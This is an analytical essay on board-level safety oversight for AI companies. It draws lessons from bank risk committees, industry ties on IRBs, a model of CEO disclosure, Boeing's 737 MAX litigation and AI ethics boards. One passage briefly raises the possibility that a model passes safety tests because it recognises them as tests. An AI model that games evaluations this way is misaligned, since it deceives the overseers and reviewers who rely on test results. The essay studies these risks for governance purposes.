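After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them. It also compared banks just above and just below the asset thresholds, in a sample of 94. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk. The paper found weak evidence that appointing an officer increased risk, perhaps because executives felt safer taking chances.

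In the two bank studies, Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing an officer had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured only whether the post and the committee existed. A bank can satisfy the law by appointing someone whom its traders ignore. A company could likewise meet the White House Accord's call for board committees by creating one that has no influence.

Both studies also use share prices, which measure harm to shareholders. A dangerous AI model could hurt many other people before its developer's shares fell, so even a clear result from banking would not show how well a safety officer protects the public.

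### Industry ties on human-subjects boards

An institutional review board (IRB) decides whether a study on people is ethical and safe enough to begin. Drug companies sponsor many of these studies, and doctors on the boards often work with the same companies. Campbell and colleagues surveyed 893 IRB members at 100 academic institutions for *Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (2006). In the past year, 36% of members had at least one tie to industry, such as consulting, paid talks or royalties.

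Most of these ties would not affect a particular vote, because the board might never see a study by that company. But 15% of those questioned had, in the past year, reviewed at least one proposal from a company they had ties to or from its competitor, according to Imaging Technology News. Most members thought their ties would not influence them. There were 574 replies, all anonymous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials*. Anonymity may have encouraged members to be candid, but it doesn't help people notice their own bias.

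A 2015 follow-up found that IRB members had about as many industry ties as before, but fewer felt pressure from their institution to approve a study (*Study suggests progress in reporting, management of IRB conflicts of interest*, 2015). About one in five members did not always report their ties, compared with nearly half in 2005 (Grens, *More Transparency in IRB-Industry Ties*, 2015). Institutions can apparently change how members handle conflicts without having to find members who have none. This is encouraging for AI companies because nearly everyone who understands the models has worked for a developer.

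The surveys do not show whether members with conflicts of interest approved worse studies. Campbell said that finding out would mean "going back to cases where there are problems" and tracing whether a member's ties had an effect. An AI company could make such research possible by recording each reviewer's financial interests, recommendation and vote, along with management's final decision. Researchers could then check whether reviewers with more stock approved models more readily.

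Bias can also come from personal ties and rivalries, as well as money. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 IRB chairs, administrators and members. Some members wanted to help a colleague whose study they were reviewing, and others were competing with the researcher. Members could also favour a study because it would bring money to their institution. They often decided for themselves whether to step aside. Practice varied widely, and some members with conflicts took part in the discussion or even voted.

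### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Independence can also lead a chief executive to hide information from the board, according to a 2007 model by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira. They assume that the chief executive knows more than the directors, values control over the company's projects, and sometimes prefers a different project from the one shareholders would choose.

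In the model, the board monitors the chief executive and may take over the decision. If it leaves the decision to him, it gives him advice. Better information makes the advice more useful, but also makes it more worthwhile for the board to step in. An independent board monitors more closely, so the chief executive has more to lose by sharing what he knows.

A simplified version shows the trade-off. Let *B* be the value he places on control and *a* the extra value of good advice. The board takes over with probability *p* if he keeps quiet and with a higher probability *q* if he shares. He shares when

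(1 − *q*)(*B* + *a*) > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Suppose keeping control is worth 10 to a CEO, and sharing information with the board gets him advice worth another 2 if he keeps control. With a friendly board, sharing raises the chance that the board takes control from 5% to 10%. He expects 10.8 if he shares and 9.5 if he doesn't, so he shares. With a strict board, sharing raises that chance from 20% to 50%. He expects 6 if he shares and 8 if he doesn't, so he keeps quiet. The strict board still intervenes more often than the friendly one, but with less information. Adams and Ferreira therefore concluded that shareholders can sometimes be better off with a friendly board.

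This is a poor argument for friendly safety committees, because a safety committee mostly checks management and may offer little advice that a chief executive wants. If *a* is zero in the formula, the chief executive never gains by sharing information, however friendly the committee is. Friendlier members would then scrutinize management less without receiving better information. A right to see every test result would improve their information.

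The model also assumes that the chief executive gets his way when the board does nothing. If he needs approval before a launch, the reverse is true, because his silence then delays the product. The informal delays that Zico Kolter described at OpenAI fit this reasoning. Reports from employees or outside assessors and penalties for hiding evidence also weaken the trade-off. It is weaker, too, when the chief executive wants the same level of safety as the committee, though such a company needs the committee less.

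Some companies separate advising managers from monitoring them. In a two-tier board, as in Germany, one body monitors the managers who run the company. A chief executive might speak more freely to advisers who cannot overrule him, but only if he trusts them not to tell the monitors. That would be bad for safety, because the monitors are the people who most need to hear about an alarming test result.

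### Boeing's directors and the 737 MAX

Boeing's board shows that independence achieves little when directors do not ask for safety information. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Most of Boeing's directors were outsiders, but no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety.

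Stockholders sued the directors in Delaware. Under a doctrine from the 1996 *Caremark* case, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The court treated food safety as "mission critical" for a company that sold only food.

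In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing and let the main claim against its directors proceed. According to the stockholders, the board had no regular schedule for discussing safety and did not require managers to report on it. The directors allegedly treated the first crash as a public-relations problem and did not properly investigate whether the plane was safe. Zurn had to assume these allegations were true at that stage, and they were never tested at trial. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

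Boeing created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee of its board in August 2019. In January 2024, a fuselage panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. One failure does not show that the committee was useless, since nobody knows how many problems it prevented. But the next month, an expert panel that reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees viewed the company's safety culture differently. It also found that employees who certified planes on the FAA's behalf could still face retaliation, so the new committee had not removed the pressure on the people who supplied its facts.

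The same law applies to OpenAI Group and Anthropic, so if their directors never asked about dangerous models, stockholders could cite Boeing and Blue Bell against them. But the doctrine requires only a good-faith effort, so regular reports to a committee would probably satisfy it even if the members were timid. Any damages would normally go to the company, so people harmed by a model would need to bring a different claim.

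### Proposals for AI companies

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices for a company that wants outside review: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. It does not recommend one design for every company. A board inside the company may get information more easily, for instance, while a separate legal body is harder for management to control.

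Whether decisions are binding seems the most important of the five, but advice can sometimes stop a product. Axon, which makes Taser weapons, had an AI ethics board that could only advise. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones a few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. The members' independent reputations gave them influence that their formal role did not, but they could resign only once.

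Resources are easier to protect in advance. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Meta's platforms. An AI developer could fund a safety board the same way, so that management could not cut its budget after an unwelcome decision. However, the Oversight Board usually rules on individual posts after the fact, while a safety board would need to act before a launch.

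Schuett separately proposed an internal audit team, which would give either kind of board better information. In 2025, Campos and colleagues combined several of these functions in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They recommended that developers have different people take risks, advise on them, audit the process and oversee it at board level.

These proposals borrow from industries where the evidence is mixed, and there are too few frontier developers for a study like Klein's. The bank and audit research is mainly a reason to be cautious about rules that only require a committee to exist. We can learn much less from it about a committee with a veto and its own source of information, because neither the 1999 listing rule nor Dodd-Frank created a committee with a veto over a product.

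### Can outsiders judge a frontier model?

The main objection to independent safety boards is that outsiders do not understand the models well enough. A part-time director may not be able to tell whether a model passed a test because it was safe or because it recognised the test. She might approve a dangerous model, or delay a harmless one because an unusual result alarmed her. The people best able to judge often work for the developer or one of its rivals.

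Independent directors on bank risk committees have often lacked relevant expertise too. In 69% of the yearly observations that Ellul and Yerramilli collected, none had worked in finance. They also found that banks with more financially experienced outside directors tended to have weaker internal risk functions, possibly because the banks treated the two as substitutes. An AI company could make the same mistake by appointing a famous researcher to its board and then neglecting the staff who run its safety tests.

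A board committee can hire the expertise it lacks, as audit committees do under US law. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committees of listed companies, rather than their managers, have appointed and overseen the outside auditor. The committees can also hire their own lawyers and other advisers, and the company has to pay.

A safety committee with the same rights could ask its own engineers to repeat a suspicious test. This would solve much of the problem, provided the engineers had access to the model and management could not dismiss them. A chief executive would also gain less by withholding the result, because the committee could get it from its own engineers.

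Hiring independent experts is harder in AI than in accounting. Thousands of accountants can check a set of books against agreed standards, but few people can test a frontier model for deception, and they disagree about how to do it. Developers can also offer these people stock worth far more than a committee's salary. Some of the best candidates will already own developers' stock, so the committee would need rules on selling it or stepping aside.

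Hired experts also answer the questions members ask, and a committee with no technical member may not know which questions matter. It would be sensible to have at least one or two technical members, as OpenAI's committee does with Kolter and Paul Christiano. The other members need to know enough to recognise a weak answer and be willing to delay a launch until they get a better one, but they do not all need to be able to test a model.
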